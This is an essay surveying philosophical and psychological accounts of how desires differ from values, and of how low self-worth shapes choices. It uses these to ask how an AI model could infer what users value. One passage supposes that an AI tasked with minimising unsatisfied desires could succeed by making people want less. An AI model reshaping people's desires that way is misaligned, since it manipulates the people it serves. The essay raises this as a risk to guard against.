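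People can be drawn to a drug without noticing. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users could press one button for cocaine and another for salt water. The cocaine dose was too low to produce any pleasure or detectable effect on the heart, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted they had tried the two equally.

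Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction develops because repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive to reminders of the drug, so their "wanting" grows even if their enjoyment stays the same or declines. A rival theory is that addicts mainly take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. If so, their drug use serves something most people value, avoiding suffering, and there is less of a split between what they want and what they value. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but they point out that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended and that cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild and brief.

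The evidence from healthy people is weaker. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm while sensors recorded their facial muscle activity. Compared with the placebo group, those on the dopamine blocker put about 7% less effort into getting the milk, and those on the opioid blocker about 8% less. Only the opioid blocker seemed to weaken people's smiles at rewards they liked, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither drug changed the volunteers' ratings of how much they wanted or liked the rewards. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the same dopamine blocker had no significant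 effect on wanting, and the opioid blocker had none on liking.

Wanting and liking may therefore go together most of the time. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats this as the norm and notes that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, or conditions such as addiction. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, users of social networking sites who reacted more strongly to the sites' logos also reported more wanting (a correlation of 0.21), but not significantly more liking (0.07). Yet liking predicted the time they spent on the sites better than wanting did, explaining 5.3% of the variation, with wanting adding another 2.1%. The woman may well enjoy the feed that takes up eight of her ten evenings, so one can't assume that she wants it without liking it.

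### Sotala's case against utility functions

Economists usually represent what a person wants with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected number. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that this treats preferences as black boxes, because it maps the state of the person and the world to a choice without distinguishing a craving from an enjoyment. He thinks this is a more serious problem than the well-known finding that people's choices are inconsistent.

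One of Sotala's examples is a test of self-control in young children. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, and so get two. A utility function inferred from these choices would rank two treats above five. Sotala presumes that the children weren't happy with the outcome, although the researchers didn't report their reactions. An economist could still use a utility function and treat the choices as mistakes, but the record of where the children pointed doesn't show that they were mistakes.

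A black box is also little help when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made sense because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. Nobody could work that out from the old preference without knowing why people had it. The blogger Beren, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, adds that people often don't know what they want out of life, while a utility maximiser never faces that uncertainty.

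Sotala proposes instead that values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward and now care about for their own sake. Such concepts carry a good or bad feeling. A child who finds that friends bring comfort may grow up to value friendship even when it brings no comfort. "Wanting" and "liking" can occur separately, and Sotala gives more weight to "liking" because "wanting" without it seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

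"Liking" works well as a test for values in the case of the cocaine users. They were drawn to a button that gave them no pleasure, so there is no reason to think they valued it. The test works less well for a woman who sits with her dying father every afternoon. She may not enjoy any of it, yet it may matter to her more than anything else she does that year. Sotala could reply that she has a good feeling about the idea of being there for her father. But then the test is how she feels about the idea of what she does, rather than whether she enjoys doing it, and people can have good feelings about ideas for many reasons.

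Sotala also admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they have about their own desires.

### Frankfurt's second-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made desires about desires famous in 1971 by comparing two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but one hates his craving and wishes it didn't control him, while the other doesn't care either way. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms for this difference in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's *will* is whichever desire produces action. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, and someone who has none is a *wanton*.

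Frankfurt needed the idea of a volition because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagined a therapist who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The therapist has a second-order desire for the craving, but he doesn't want the craving to be his will, since he doesn't intend to take the drug.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. As a test for values, his idea would be that a desire reflects a value if the person wants it to be the desire they act on. By that test, an unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, however often he takes it. A woman who wishes her feed had less of a hold on her doesn't value watching it either.

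The test gives odd results for people who have no views about their desires. Frankfurt counted young children as wantons, but a three-year-old can care about her brother before she has any opinion about caring for him. Adults, too, rarely consider whether they want their affection for a friend to move them to act.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that higher-order desires have no special authority, because they are only more desires. An addict's wish to be free of his craving competes with the craving, and the fact that the wish is about a desire doesn't settle which should prevail. A third-order desire could approve of the wish, but the same question would arise about that desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of the desires, but Watson thought this ended it arbitrarily.

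The objection applies to ordinary desires. Suppose the woman wishes she didn't want the feed because a colleague once made fun of people who spend their evenings on their phones. Her wish is second-order because it is about one of her desires, but it may reflect only embarrassment. She might even care more about the feed than about the colleague's opinion.

### Watson's judgements of what is good

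Watson thinks that to value something is to judge it good or worth pursuing. He takes this from Plato, who thought such judgements themselves motivate us. Watson contrasts this with a view he associates with Hume, on which reason only works out how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere. If Plato is right, what a person "most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest, and these can differ.

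One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. According to Watson, the player sees no good in injuring his opponent, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. If the player listed everything that counted in favour of each possible outcome, the injury wouldn't be on the list.

More often, a person values what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire suggests. The object of a desire also doesn't show whether the desire is a value. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating. For Watson, her reason for wanting to eat is what matters. He also accepts that some values depend on appetites, because people wouldn't value a good meal as they do if food never appealed to them.

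A desire can be strong and lasting without being a value. Watson contrasts a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life. The celibate man sees something good in sex and loses it when he gives it up for something better. The man who blames the devil desires sex but sees nothing good in it, so from his point of view he loses nothing by going without.

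Watson uses this man to show that a person can desire something he doesn't value at all, but the example also reveals a weakness in his test. The man's judgement rests on a belief about the devil, and if that belief is false, he may be wrong to think that physical intimacy doesn't matter to him. Watson's test leaves hardly any room for this mistake, because it equates what the man values with what he judges to be good. The test works better for the squash player, whose urge passes quickly, than for someone who has disapproved of himself for thirty years.

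### Lewis's desire to desire

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain valuing through desires alone. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. He too considers an addict, who desires his high but doesn't desire to desire it. The addict would like to desire sobriety, even though it has no appeal for him at the moment, so according to Lewis he values sobriety and not the high.

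By Lewis's definition, people can value things that no longer attract them. A depressed painter may feel no desire to paint but badly want the desire back. It is natural to say that painting still matters to her, and by Lewis's definition she still values it. A record of her behaviour would show only that she had stopped painting.

Frankfurt's therapist is a problem for the definition. He desires to desire the drug, so by the definition he seems to value it, which is absurd. The obvious fix is to count only desires that a person wants for their own sake. The therapist wants the craving only because it would make him better at his job, so he would no longer count as valuing the drug. This doesn't answer Watson's objection, because a desire to desire is still a desire. Lewis can accept that as long as he is only saying what valuing consists in. An AI that has to choose between the addict's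 craving and his wish to be sober would also need a reason to favor the wish.

Lewis distinguishes between what people value now and what is a value. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and he asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes conditions to be ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as a human being can. A person who has never done this can be mistaken about whether it is a value. The woman might have no desire to desire company until she vividly imagines ten years of quiet evenings.

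### Byrnes and Wentworth on staying in bed

In the comments on a LessWrong post about what the alignment problem is, Byrnes and Wentworth disagreed about how values differ from desires. Byrnes argued that Wentworth's definition of values really describes desires. As a test, he suggested asking someone in the street for ten everyday examples in which their desires and values differ. He predicted that Wentworth's definition would match the desire every time.

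Wentworth disagreed. He thinks desires mostly track immediate or expected rewards, while values are what the brain infers to be the source of those rewards, often several steps back. The woman's good mood after a phone call is a reward. Its source might be her friend's jokes or, further back, the fact that somebody has known her for twenty years. On Wentworth's account, this distance from the reward would explain why values seem "deeper" and less short-sighted than desires.

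Byrnes replied that desires can be long-term too, as when someone very much wants to be a father one day. People also both desire and value peace. He proposed instead that something is a value if it is motivating and the idea of oneself doing it is *also* motivating. His example is a person who stays in bed past the alarm, though he will probably miss the train and have to walk to work in cold rain. The feel of the pillow motivates him but the idea of himself still lying there does not, so he desires to stay in bed but doesn't value it.

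Byrnes's account differs from Lewis's because it requires the thing itself to be motivating. According to Lewis, the depressed painter values painting despite feeling no pull towards it, but according to Byrnes, this is true only if some trace of the pull remains.

Wentworth agrees that thoughts about oneself are a large part of how people judge their values, especially when something like heroin makes their rewards misleading, but he thinks his own account predicts this. If something is really valuable to a person, their brain expects several rewards from it, including from the thing itself, from the thought of doing it and from the approval of friends. When some of these are missing, the brain takes this as a sign that the others may not reflect its values. On this account, the sleeper's dislike of the idea of himself in bed is evidence about his values, and other evidence could outweigh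 it. For Byrnes, that dislike is part of what makes staying in bed a desire and not a value.

Another reader objected that the sleeper just has conflicting values. If he found that a wooden log had replaced his pillow, the reader argued, the idea of himself fixing this would be quite motivating, so comfort seems to pass Byrnes's own test. Byrnes answered that the groaning sleeper, if asked, would say that staying in bed didn't accord with his values. If his values ever conflicted, the conflict ended long ago in favour of getting up, yet he is still in bed. Byrnes added that "I don't always act in accordance with my values" makes sense as a confession, which it couldn't if people always acted on one value or another. The response was that it really means "I don't always endorse the way my value conflicts resolve".

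The log does show that the sleeper values comfort in general, but not that he values another half-hour in bed if it means a wet walk to work, which is what Byrnes was asking about. And if the confession is about endorsement, as the objector says, then the objector needs the same distinction as Byrnes, in different words. An assistant deciding whether to sound the alarm again would make the same decision whichever description it used.

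Another objection from the discussion is harder to answer. People often describe their values in ways that make them look good, deceive themselves when it suits them and are poor at introspection, so a test based on how they see themselves will tend to reward a flattering self-image. Byrnes's first condition helps somewhat, since a man who likes the idea of himself at the opera but never feels like going doesn't count as valuing opera. But a literature professor who has loved romance novels all her life and is embarrassed by the idea of herself reading one would still count as merely desiring them.

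Byrnes himself noted that the same plan can appeal to a person or put them off, depending on how they think about it. This happens with addictions, but also with everyday decisions such as what to eat. He thought it was unclear what an AI aligned with the person's values should do in such a case.

### The removal test

The two also disagreed about scratching an itchy nose. Byrnes thinks people desire it but don't value it. Wentworth thinks it is a value, though not a very important one, and that an AI serving human values should make sure the nose gets scratched, all else equal. Byrnes replied that he would be just as happy if the AI stopped the itch, but that if he really wanted children, he would not be happy for the AI to remove that desire.

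One possible test is whether the person would be content to lose the desire instead of satisfying it. If so, it is a mere desire. If they would object, there is a value behind it. Watson made a similar point in 1975. An unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant and get in the way of other things, which is a reason to get rid of it. A tranquilliser or a cold shower may do this just as well as getting the thing desired, but people who value something want the thing itself.

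The difference would matter a great deal for a powerful AI. If its task were to leave as few desires unsatisfied as possible, it could succeed by making people want less. As a safeguard, Sotala suggests that the AI change someone's mind only if it has first worked out that the person, given their values, would approve of the change.

The removal test works quite well for appetites. Many people would be glad never to feel hungry at a bus stop again, but far fewer would give up their enjoyment of food. This fits Watson's remark that people value eating partly because food appeals to them.

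The removal test goes wrong when valuing something hurts. A couple who have tried for years to have a child may wish they could stop wanting one. If they would take a pill to end the longing, the test classes it as a mere desire, like the itch. That seems wrong, and Byrnes's other test gives the opposite result, since the idea of themselves as parents may appeal to them as much as ever. The removal test can also class a mere desire as a value, because some people would refuse to let an AI alter their minds at all, even if they would lose only a taste for salted peanuts.

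The timing of the question also matters. Before the change, people can say what they would be giving up, but afterwards they no longer want it and probably won't complain. An AI that asked only afterwards would therefore judge nearly every removal a success.

### Values that a person denies

Frankfurt, Watson, Lewis and Byrnes all rely on some form of approval by the person, whether a higher-order desire, a judgement that something is good or a motivating thought about oneself. The removal test does too, because the person decides whether losing the desire would be a loss. Such tests are good at setting aside unwanted urges, but they often fail to recognise a value that the person denies. People who deny that something matters to them usually don't endorse it either, so the tests treat it like a craving.

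The man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations would fail all five tests. He doesn't want the inclinations to move him, sees no good in them and doesn't desire to have them. He hates the idea of acting on them, and he would gladly take a pill to get rid of them. All five results follow from his belief about the devil, so together they are hardly better evidence that he doesn't value sex than any one of them is alone.

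Some denials are shallower than this. The woman could say that she doesn't care for company and still be drawn to the idea of herself laughing on the phone with her friend. She is wrong about herself, but she has nothing against the phone calls. Byrnes's test can detect this mistake because it depends on whether the idea motivates her, not on what she says about it. But her assistant can't observe that motivation, and if it asks her, she will probably say that she doesn't care for company.

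Lewis's ideal conditions might help with deeper denials. One would ask what the man would desire to desire if he fully imagined a life with a partner, rather than what he endorses now. Some researchers have proposed idealised desires of this kind as a target for AI. But imagining such a life might not change his mind about the devil. If the ideal conditions also include correcting his religious beliefs, whoever chooses the conditions has more or less decided the answer.

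Wentworth's account allows for values that a person denies, because it doesn't define values by approval. If closeness to another person has been rewarding for the man over many years, and the best explanation of those rewards is that he values it, then he values it whatever he believes. But the same reasoning could count a heroin user's craving as a value, unless there is some sign that the drug's rewards are misleading. One of the signs Wentworth mentions is that the person dislikes the thought of taking the drug, and the man dislikes the thought of sex in the same way. His shame alone can't establish whether the reward is misleading or the shame is.

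It is also possible that the shame expresses a value of its own. Beren's openly speculative proposal is that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives. If that is right, the man may really value chastity because he grew up with it, and tracing his bodily rewards to their source would miss that value. He could then value both chastity and closeness while admitting to only one.

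The results below come from applying the tests to the same five cases. Most are inferences from the definitions, because the authors rarely discuss one another's examples.

| Test | The unwilling addict's drug | Staying in bed past the alarm | Scratching an itch | A painful longing for children | Inclinations the man blames on the devil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Liking" (Sotala) | Depends on whether he still enjoys it | Value, if it is pleasant | Minor value | Value, if the thought of a child is still pleasant | Value, if he would enjoy acting on them |
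| Wanting the desire to move one (Frankfurt) | Desire | Desire | No verdict if he has no view about it | Desire | Desire |
| Judging it good (Watson) | Desire | Valued, but less than getting up | Desire, if he is only after relief | Value | Desire |
| Desiring to desire it (Lewis, without ideal conditions) | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire |
| The thing and the idea of oneself doing it both motivate (Byrnes) | Desire | Desire | Desire | Value | Desire |
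| Inferred source of rewards (Wentworth) | Desire, if the drug makes rewards misleading | Probably a minor value | Minor value | Value | Possibly a value |
| Objecting to the desire's removal | Desire | Desire, if he would gladly lose his sleepiness | Desire | Desire | Desire |

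## The view that people get what they believe they deserve

The woman with the assistant might want to ring her friend and value the friendship, but still not ring because she thinks she isn't worth anyone's time. According to a popular view, beliefs like this are the main reason people's lives turn out as they do, and people end up with the jobs, partners and friends they subconsciously believe they deserve, whatever they say they want.

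The view combines three claims, which could be true or false separately. The first is that a person's *deservingness belief*, their belief about which good or bad outcomes they merit, limits what they seek and accept. The second is that people are unaware of holding such beliefs. The third concludes that someone's outcomes show only their opinion of their own merit, not their desires or values. Psychologists have found some support for the first claim but much less for the second, and some of their experiments count against the third.

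### Just-world theory

Since the 1960s, the psychologist Melvin Lerner has argued for *just-world theory*, the idea that people need to see the world as an orderly place where everyone gets what they deserve, partly because it is hard to work towards distant goals if rewards come at random. Lerner and two colleagues defined deserving as a fit between the worth of a person, or of their actions, and the worth of what happens to them, so bad outcomes fit bad people. If something terrible happens to an innocent person, an observer can restore the fit by thinking less of the victim.

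Harvey and Callan (2014), in *Getting “Just Deserts” or Seeing the “Silver Lining”*, recruited 268 people online to read a news story about a volunteer swimming coach who was seriously hurt when a tree fell on his vehicle in high winds. Some readers learned that the community loved the coach, and others that he was awaiting trial for sexually assaulting a 14-year-old boy. Readers rated how much he deserved the accident on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 1.3 in the first group and 3.3 in the second. Few people thought his conduct had caused the accident, and even those who had read about the trial gave that an average rating of only 2.0.

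Lerner thought people apply the same rule to themselves, and Harvey and Callan's second study supports him. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to think that they deserved their bad breaks (a correlation with self-esteem of −0.36) and that their own worth had caused those breaks (−0.39).

This suggests how a low opinion of oneself could limit what one gets. A man who thinks poorly of himself concludes that he deserves little, so a good outcome seems out of place. He might not ask for it, or might turn it down if offered. He might also spoil his chances in advance, which psychologists call *self-handicapping*. Before a task, a self-handicapper claims or creates a disadvantage, such as a bad night's sleep, that can later explain a failure.

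### Losing a lottery

Callan, Kay and Dawtry (2014), in *Making Sense of Misfortune*, tested these steps in a series of studies. In one, they gave people on a university campus a questionnaire with a sticky label on its cover sheet. The word under the label, WIN or LOSE, supposedly decided whether the person would get an extra £3, though everyone was paid it in the end. The researchers distributed the two versions at random. Participants then rated statements about themselves from 1 to 6, including "Right now, I feel I deserve good luck".

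Among the 73 people in the analysis, losers had lower self-esteem than winners (4.68 against 5.01, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, or *d* = 0.56). Losers also felt more deserving of bad outcomes (2.16 against 1.80, *d* = 0.49). Surprisingly, a sticky label can have these effects. But 2.16 is still well towards the "disagree" end of the scale, so the losers were only slightly less sure than the winners that they deserved good things.

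In an online study, 218 people listed either four good breaks or four bad breaks in their own lives. Those who listed bad breaks had lower self-esteem (*d* = 0.43) and felt more deserving of bad outcomes (*d* = 0.40). Callan and colleagues concluded from both studies that bad luck lowers self-esteem, which then makes people feel they deserve worse. However, self-esteem and deservingness scores correlated at −0.84 in the online study, so they shared about 70% of their variation. The two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same thing, and if so, it makes little sense to say one caused the other.

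The researchers also lowered self-esteem directly by asking some of another 190 people to list what they liked least about themselves. These people then felt more deserving of bad outcomes than people who had described an ordinary day (*d* = 0.39). Overlap between the questionnaires would also produce this result. A study of 83 students is more convincing because it measured their reactions to winning or losing the £3 lottery. The students first received false scores on an intelligence test, either 77 or 122. Students who believed they had done well rated the lottery as much fairer and more satisfactory if they won than if they lost. Among students who believed they had done badly, this gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

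The researchers also tested whether this belief affects behaviour. In a group of 59 people who were expecting an intelligence test, those who had just lost the lottery described themselves as more tired and stressed than the winners did (*d* = 0.64). Losing may simply have made them feel worse, so the researchers asked 367 people online to recall good or bad breaks, and told only some of them that tiredness and stress affect test scores. Recalling bad breaks led to more complaints of tiredness and stress only among those who had been told this, which suggests that people were preparing excuses. The result was fragile, because including one extreme participant put it just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053). Excuses also protect a person's self-image if they fail, so someone who makes them may care about doing well and be afraid of looking stupid, without thinking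 that they deserve to fail.

The study that comes closest to testing self-punishment had 180 participants, 77 in a laboratory and 103 online. After each puzzle in a reasoning test, they could press a button marked "Reward" and see "Well Done!" in green, or one marked "Punish" and see "You're Wrong!!" in red. A third button, for people who were unsure, produced no feedback. People who felt more deserving of bad outcomes pressed "Punish" more often (a correlation of 0.30, or 0.25 with one extreme participant included). But presses were rare, averaging 2.45 in 20 puzzles in the laboratory and 0.65 in 12 puzzles online.

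The instructions told participants to press "Punish" if they believed their answer was wrong, so someone who doubted their answers would press it more often even if they didn't want to be punished. Callan and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they accounted for how many puzzles each person had solved. But a person with a low opinion of themselves may solve as many puzzles as anyone else and still believe more of their answers are wrong.

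In a survey of 139 people, beliefs about deserving bad outcomes predicted thoughts of self-harm even after the researchers controlled for depression, which was the stronger predictor. These thoughts were largely confined to people with very low self-esteem. Callan and colleagues note that most of their participants did not feel they deserved bad outcomes in absolute terms. They also expect deservingness to matter mainly where a person's self-worth is at stake, and suggest that a loss of impulse control explains some self-defeating behaviour better. Opening a video feed at nine in the evening could easily be an example of such behaviour.

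Wood, Heimpel and colleagues (2009), in *This Mood Is Familiar and I Don't Deserve to Feel Better Anyway*, studied people who could make themselves feel better but don't try. In four experiments with undergraduates, they made participants sad, changed how deserving they felt, or did both. Students with low self-esteem felt less deserving of good outcomes and good moods than others, and reminders of social rejection or personal flaws could lower anyone's sense of what they deserved. Feeling undeserving reduced the motivation to improve a sad mood, but only in students with low self-esteem. These results support a limit more directly than the excuses do, since the students were passing up something pleasant. They also suggest that the limit applies only to some people, while the popular view applies it to everyone.

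### Critics and flatterers

The first half of that title mentions another reason for staying sad, that the mood is familiar. Similarly, according to the psychologist William Swann's *self-verification theory*, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they see themselves in a bad light. A stable self-image makes life more predictable, and people who think too highly of someone may expect too much of them.

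This would produce much of the same behaviour as a belief that one deserves little, but it has nothing to do with merit. A man who thinks he is bad at maths may prefer a tutor who agrees with him, even if he doesn't believe he deserves to be bad at it.

In one experiment in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) selected 26 students who thought they had one clearly good trait and one clearly bad one. After meeting briefly in groups of four, each student received three evaluations, supposedly from the others, and said whom they would like to get to know. One evaluator praised the student's best trait, one criticised the worst trait and one praised the worst trait. Of the 26 students, 16 preferred the critic to the person who had praised their worst trait, a result that was not quite significant (*p* = 0.069). But 22 preferred the person who had praised their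 best trait to the critic.

In a preliminary survey of 486 students, Swann and colleagues found that 80% of those with very low self-esteem thought they had at least one good trait, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem admitted to at least one bad one. If beliefs about merit follow such self-views, each person has many limits on what they believe they deserve. For example, a surgeon may expect the best post in the hospital but think nobody could want to marry her.

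A person's opinion of themselves may also influence how others treat them. Swann and colleagues followed 48 pairs of college roommates over a semester. Students who asked for more favourable feedback had roommates who were more eager to keep living with them. Perhaps students who kept asking about their faults put their roommates off, and so helped bring about the low opinion they expected. They may also have been difficult to live with for other reasons.

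*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies to compare self-verification with *self-enhancement*, the desire for praise whatever one thinks of oneself. The figures below are average correlations.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as whether it was accurate | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
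| Feelings after feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Which feedback or evaluator people sought | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Quality of relationships where rejection was a serious risk, such as dating | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Quality of relationships where it was not, such as many marriages | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A positive figure for self-verification means that people with low self-esteem have a weaker preference for praise than other people do. They may or may not prefer criticism. The second and third rows therefore support only part of the popular view. Most people feel better after praise, but the feedback they seek depends about as much on what they already think of themselves. Someone with a low opinion of themselves may therefore choose feedback that makes them feel worse.

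The two rows on relationships suggest that people with low self-esteem often hold back for another reason. Kwang and Swann describe a study of 50 people in which the critic also seemed likely to reject them. The usual pattern reversed, and people with negative self-views strongly favoured the flatterer. Other research they cite found that people with low self-esteem hesitate to enter new social situations unless they are almost certain of acceptance. The woman might avoid ringing her friend because she fears the friend will sound bored, and she could feel that fear even if she thought she deserved a better friend.

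Swann's theory was one of the two being tested, and he and Kwang decided which studies to exclude. Their reasons were mostly sensible, but the last row depends on those decisions. With the excluded studies put back, self-enhancement rises to 0.15 and self-verification falls to 0.17, leaving almost no difference between them.

In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann report that married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them, and more likely to divorce spouses who didn't share their negative view. Divorce is a real outcome, unlike a button press, so these findings matter more for the popular view than most laboratory results do. But the effects are small. In the three studies of separation or divorce that Kwang and Swann included in the last row, the correlations for self-verification were between 0.12 and 0.17, so it explained at most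 3% of the variation in who separated or divorced.

### Whether the belief is subconscious

Callan's group measured deservingness beliefs with questionnaires that included statements such as "I feel that I deserve to do poorly in life". One item ended with the words "deep down, I don't feel I deserve to", but people who agree with it know they hold the belief. The studies therefore provide no evidence about beliefs that people are unaware of holding.

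People may know about a belief and still not notice how it affects them. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them knew where the stockings were. Similarly, the woman might readily admit that she doesn't think much of herself, yet say she didn't ring because she was tired. This is quite plausible, but weaker than the popular view.

Ashokkumar and Swann describe experiments in which people with negative self-views chose between an evaluator who praised them and one who criticised them. When they had to choose quickly, or while keeping a phone number in mind, they chose the one who praised them. They chose the critic only when they had time to think. If a subconscious belief made people choose critics, the effect should be strongest when they have no time to think. In another study, people thought aloud while choosing. One liked the favourable evaluation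 at first but added that the critic "seems to know more about me", which is a reason about accuracy rather than merit. The experiments on choice blindness showed that the reasons people give for their choices aren't very reliable, but the effect of time pressure doesn't depend on those reasons.

The best evidence for a less conscious process comes from *Consistency over flattery*, in which Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues had 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard give a speech to two interviewers. The interviewers either smiled and praised the speech or frowned and criticised it. Students reported a worse mood after criticism than after praise, regardless of their self-esteem. But after criticism, blood pressure rose more in students with high self-esteem than in those with low self-esteem. In students with low self-esteem, it rose slightly more after praise than after criticism, although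 this difference was only marginally significant.

The Berkeley students' faces and posture also depended on their self-esteem. Those with high self-esteem looked more unhappy after criticism than after praise, while those with low self-esteem looked about the same after both. The Harvard students went on to make collages, which six professional artists rated. Those with low self-esteem made more creative collages if the interviewers had criticised them.

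Praise may therefore strain people with low self-esteem in a way they don't report. But Ayduk and colleagues measured self-esteem with a questionnaire, so the students knew what they thought of themselves. The researchers also caution that blood pressure reflects thoughts about a situation as well as feelings about it. Someone who expects to do badly may just be startled to hear that they did well. The results are evidence of unreported reactions, but not of a hidden belief about what people deserve.

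The subconscious version is also hard to test, because its supporters can infer the belief from the outcome it is supposed to explain. If the woman says she deserves good friends but spends her evenings alone, they can say she subconsciously believes otherwise, and if she does find good friends, they can say she subconsciously believed she deserved them. A fair test would measure the subconscious belief in some other way, before the outcome, and check whether it predicts anything that the person's stated beliefs do not.

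### What outcomes show

The £3 lottery is a good counterexample to the claim that outcomes show what people think they deserve. Chance alone decided who lost, and the losers felt less deserving afterwards. A supporter of the popular view who met them later, without knowing about the lottery, might have concluded that they lost because they felt less deserving.

The same mistake is possible with more serious outcomes. Callan and colleagues cite a 1973 study of young American men who learned through a draft lottery whether they were likely to be sent to Vietnam. Those who drew bad numbers came to think less of themselves. Callan and colleagues also mention disadvantaged groups whose members blame their low position on inferior ability rather than discrimination or misfortune. If a worker whose employer never promotes people like her comes to believe she doesn't deserve a promotion, her belief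 may be a result of her position rather than its cause.

According to just-world theory, people also have a motive to believe the popular view whether or not it is true. Many people find it disturbing when something bad happens to someone who has done nothing wrong. The view relieves that discomfort by placing the cause in the victim's own mind, so people don't need to find a misdeed. Successful people have a further reason to like it. This doesn't show that the view is false, but it makes the view's popularity poor evidence that it is true.

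Believing that one deserves little is also different from expecting little. A prisoner can be certain that he deserves to go free and that he won't. Similarly, a person who asks for little may just be realistic about what others will give. Yet the questionnaire that Callan and colleagues used to measure whether people felt they deserved to fail a test included the statements "I feel I have a good shot at achieving a good score" and "I feel confident about my ability to perform well", which are about expectations.

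Even when people's beliefs about what they deserve limit what they seek, their choices can still show what they want. An actress who turns down the lead because she thinks she doesn't deserve it, but takes a small part in the same play, still wants to be on stage, and she may want the lead too.

### Low expectations and denied values

Like the popular view, Wentworth and Lorell's claim that people can value things they deny valuing gives observers a reason to distrust what people say. But Wentworth and Lorell would still treat the woman's good moods after phone calls as evidence of what she values. A supporter of the popular view would say that her eight evenings on the feed show only how little she thinks she deserves, and that anyone who infers her values from them will be misled.

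Both accounts could be true of her. She may value the friendship but think she has no claim on her friend's time, and say she doesn't care for company because that is easier than saying nobody would want hers. Her low opinion of herself would then explain why she denies valuing the friendship.

Her opinion of herself could also affect how she feels after a good evening. Ashokkumar and Swann mention research in which people with low self-esteem felt anxious after a success. If the woman felt uneasy after a friendly phone call, her assistant might conclude that she doesn't value such calls. But her opinion of herself could have caused the unease regardless of what she valued, just as an aversion to insects could have caused the man's disgust at the ant larvae.

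The figures on feedback suggest that what people with low self-esteem report feeling is still a better guide to what they would enjoy than what they choose. Kwang and Swann, however, see no compelling reason to treat feelings as a better guide to what people want. They suspect that people like praise mainly because it tends to come with other good things, such as a pay rise or a new friend. That is a fair point about praise, but it applies less to the phone calls, because the friend's company is already one of those good things.

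### An assistant that takes low expectations at face value

Suppose the assistant treats the woman's eight evenings on the feed as a record of her values, so it stops suggesting phone calls and keeps the feed ready. If she has been avoiding the phone because she thinks she isn't worth her friend's time, she is now less likely to find out that she is wrong. The friend may also call less often, and the woman could take that as confirmation.

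This is an inference from research that didn't involve AI, and most of the experiments lasted less than an hour. But Callan and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time, in which low self-esteem led to more self-handicapping, which in turn lowered self-esteem. They speculate that deservingness beliefs and self-handicapping reinforce each other in a similar way. An assistant that arranged someone's life around their low expectations would support one half of such a cycle.

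Requests can be misleading too. A man who asks an AI to help him write to his employer may request a 2% pay rise because he thinks he doesn't deserve more. If the AI treats that figure as what he wants, it will write a letter asking for 2%. Taking such a belief into account can even reverse which of two options a person's behaviour suggests they prefer.

An AI could also make the opposite mistake by treating every modest request as a sign of low self-worth. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people have positive views of themselves, so this guess would often be wrong. It would irritate someone who likes quiet evenings and doesn't want to explain them. If the AI could also dismiss every refusal as the result of a hidden belief, the person could not correct its guess.

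The assistant could ask the woman what keeps her from ringing, since people do report such beliefs when asked. She might answer "I'd rather read", which is a preference, or "they wouldn't want to hear from me", which is a belief about how others see her. If she gave the second answer, telling her how wonderful she is would probably not help much, because people with low self-esteem tend to discount praise that doesn't fit their view of themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a more promising approach. People with low self-esteem wrote about why their partner admired them, starting from a compliment their partner had given them. They felt better about themselves and their relationship, and the effect was still there two weeks later.

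## Inferring values from what people do

An assistant that questioned the woman every evening would soon annoy her, and she might not know the answers. But it already has a record of what she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from such a record, using a model of how the person turns goals into actions. The inferred goals depend heavily on that model.

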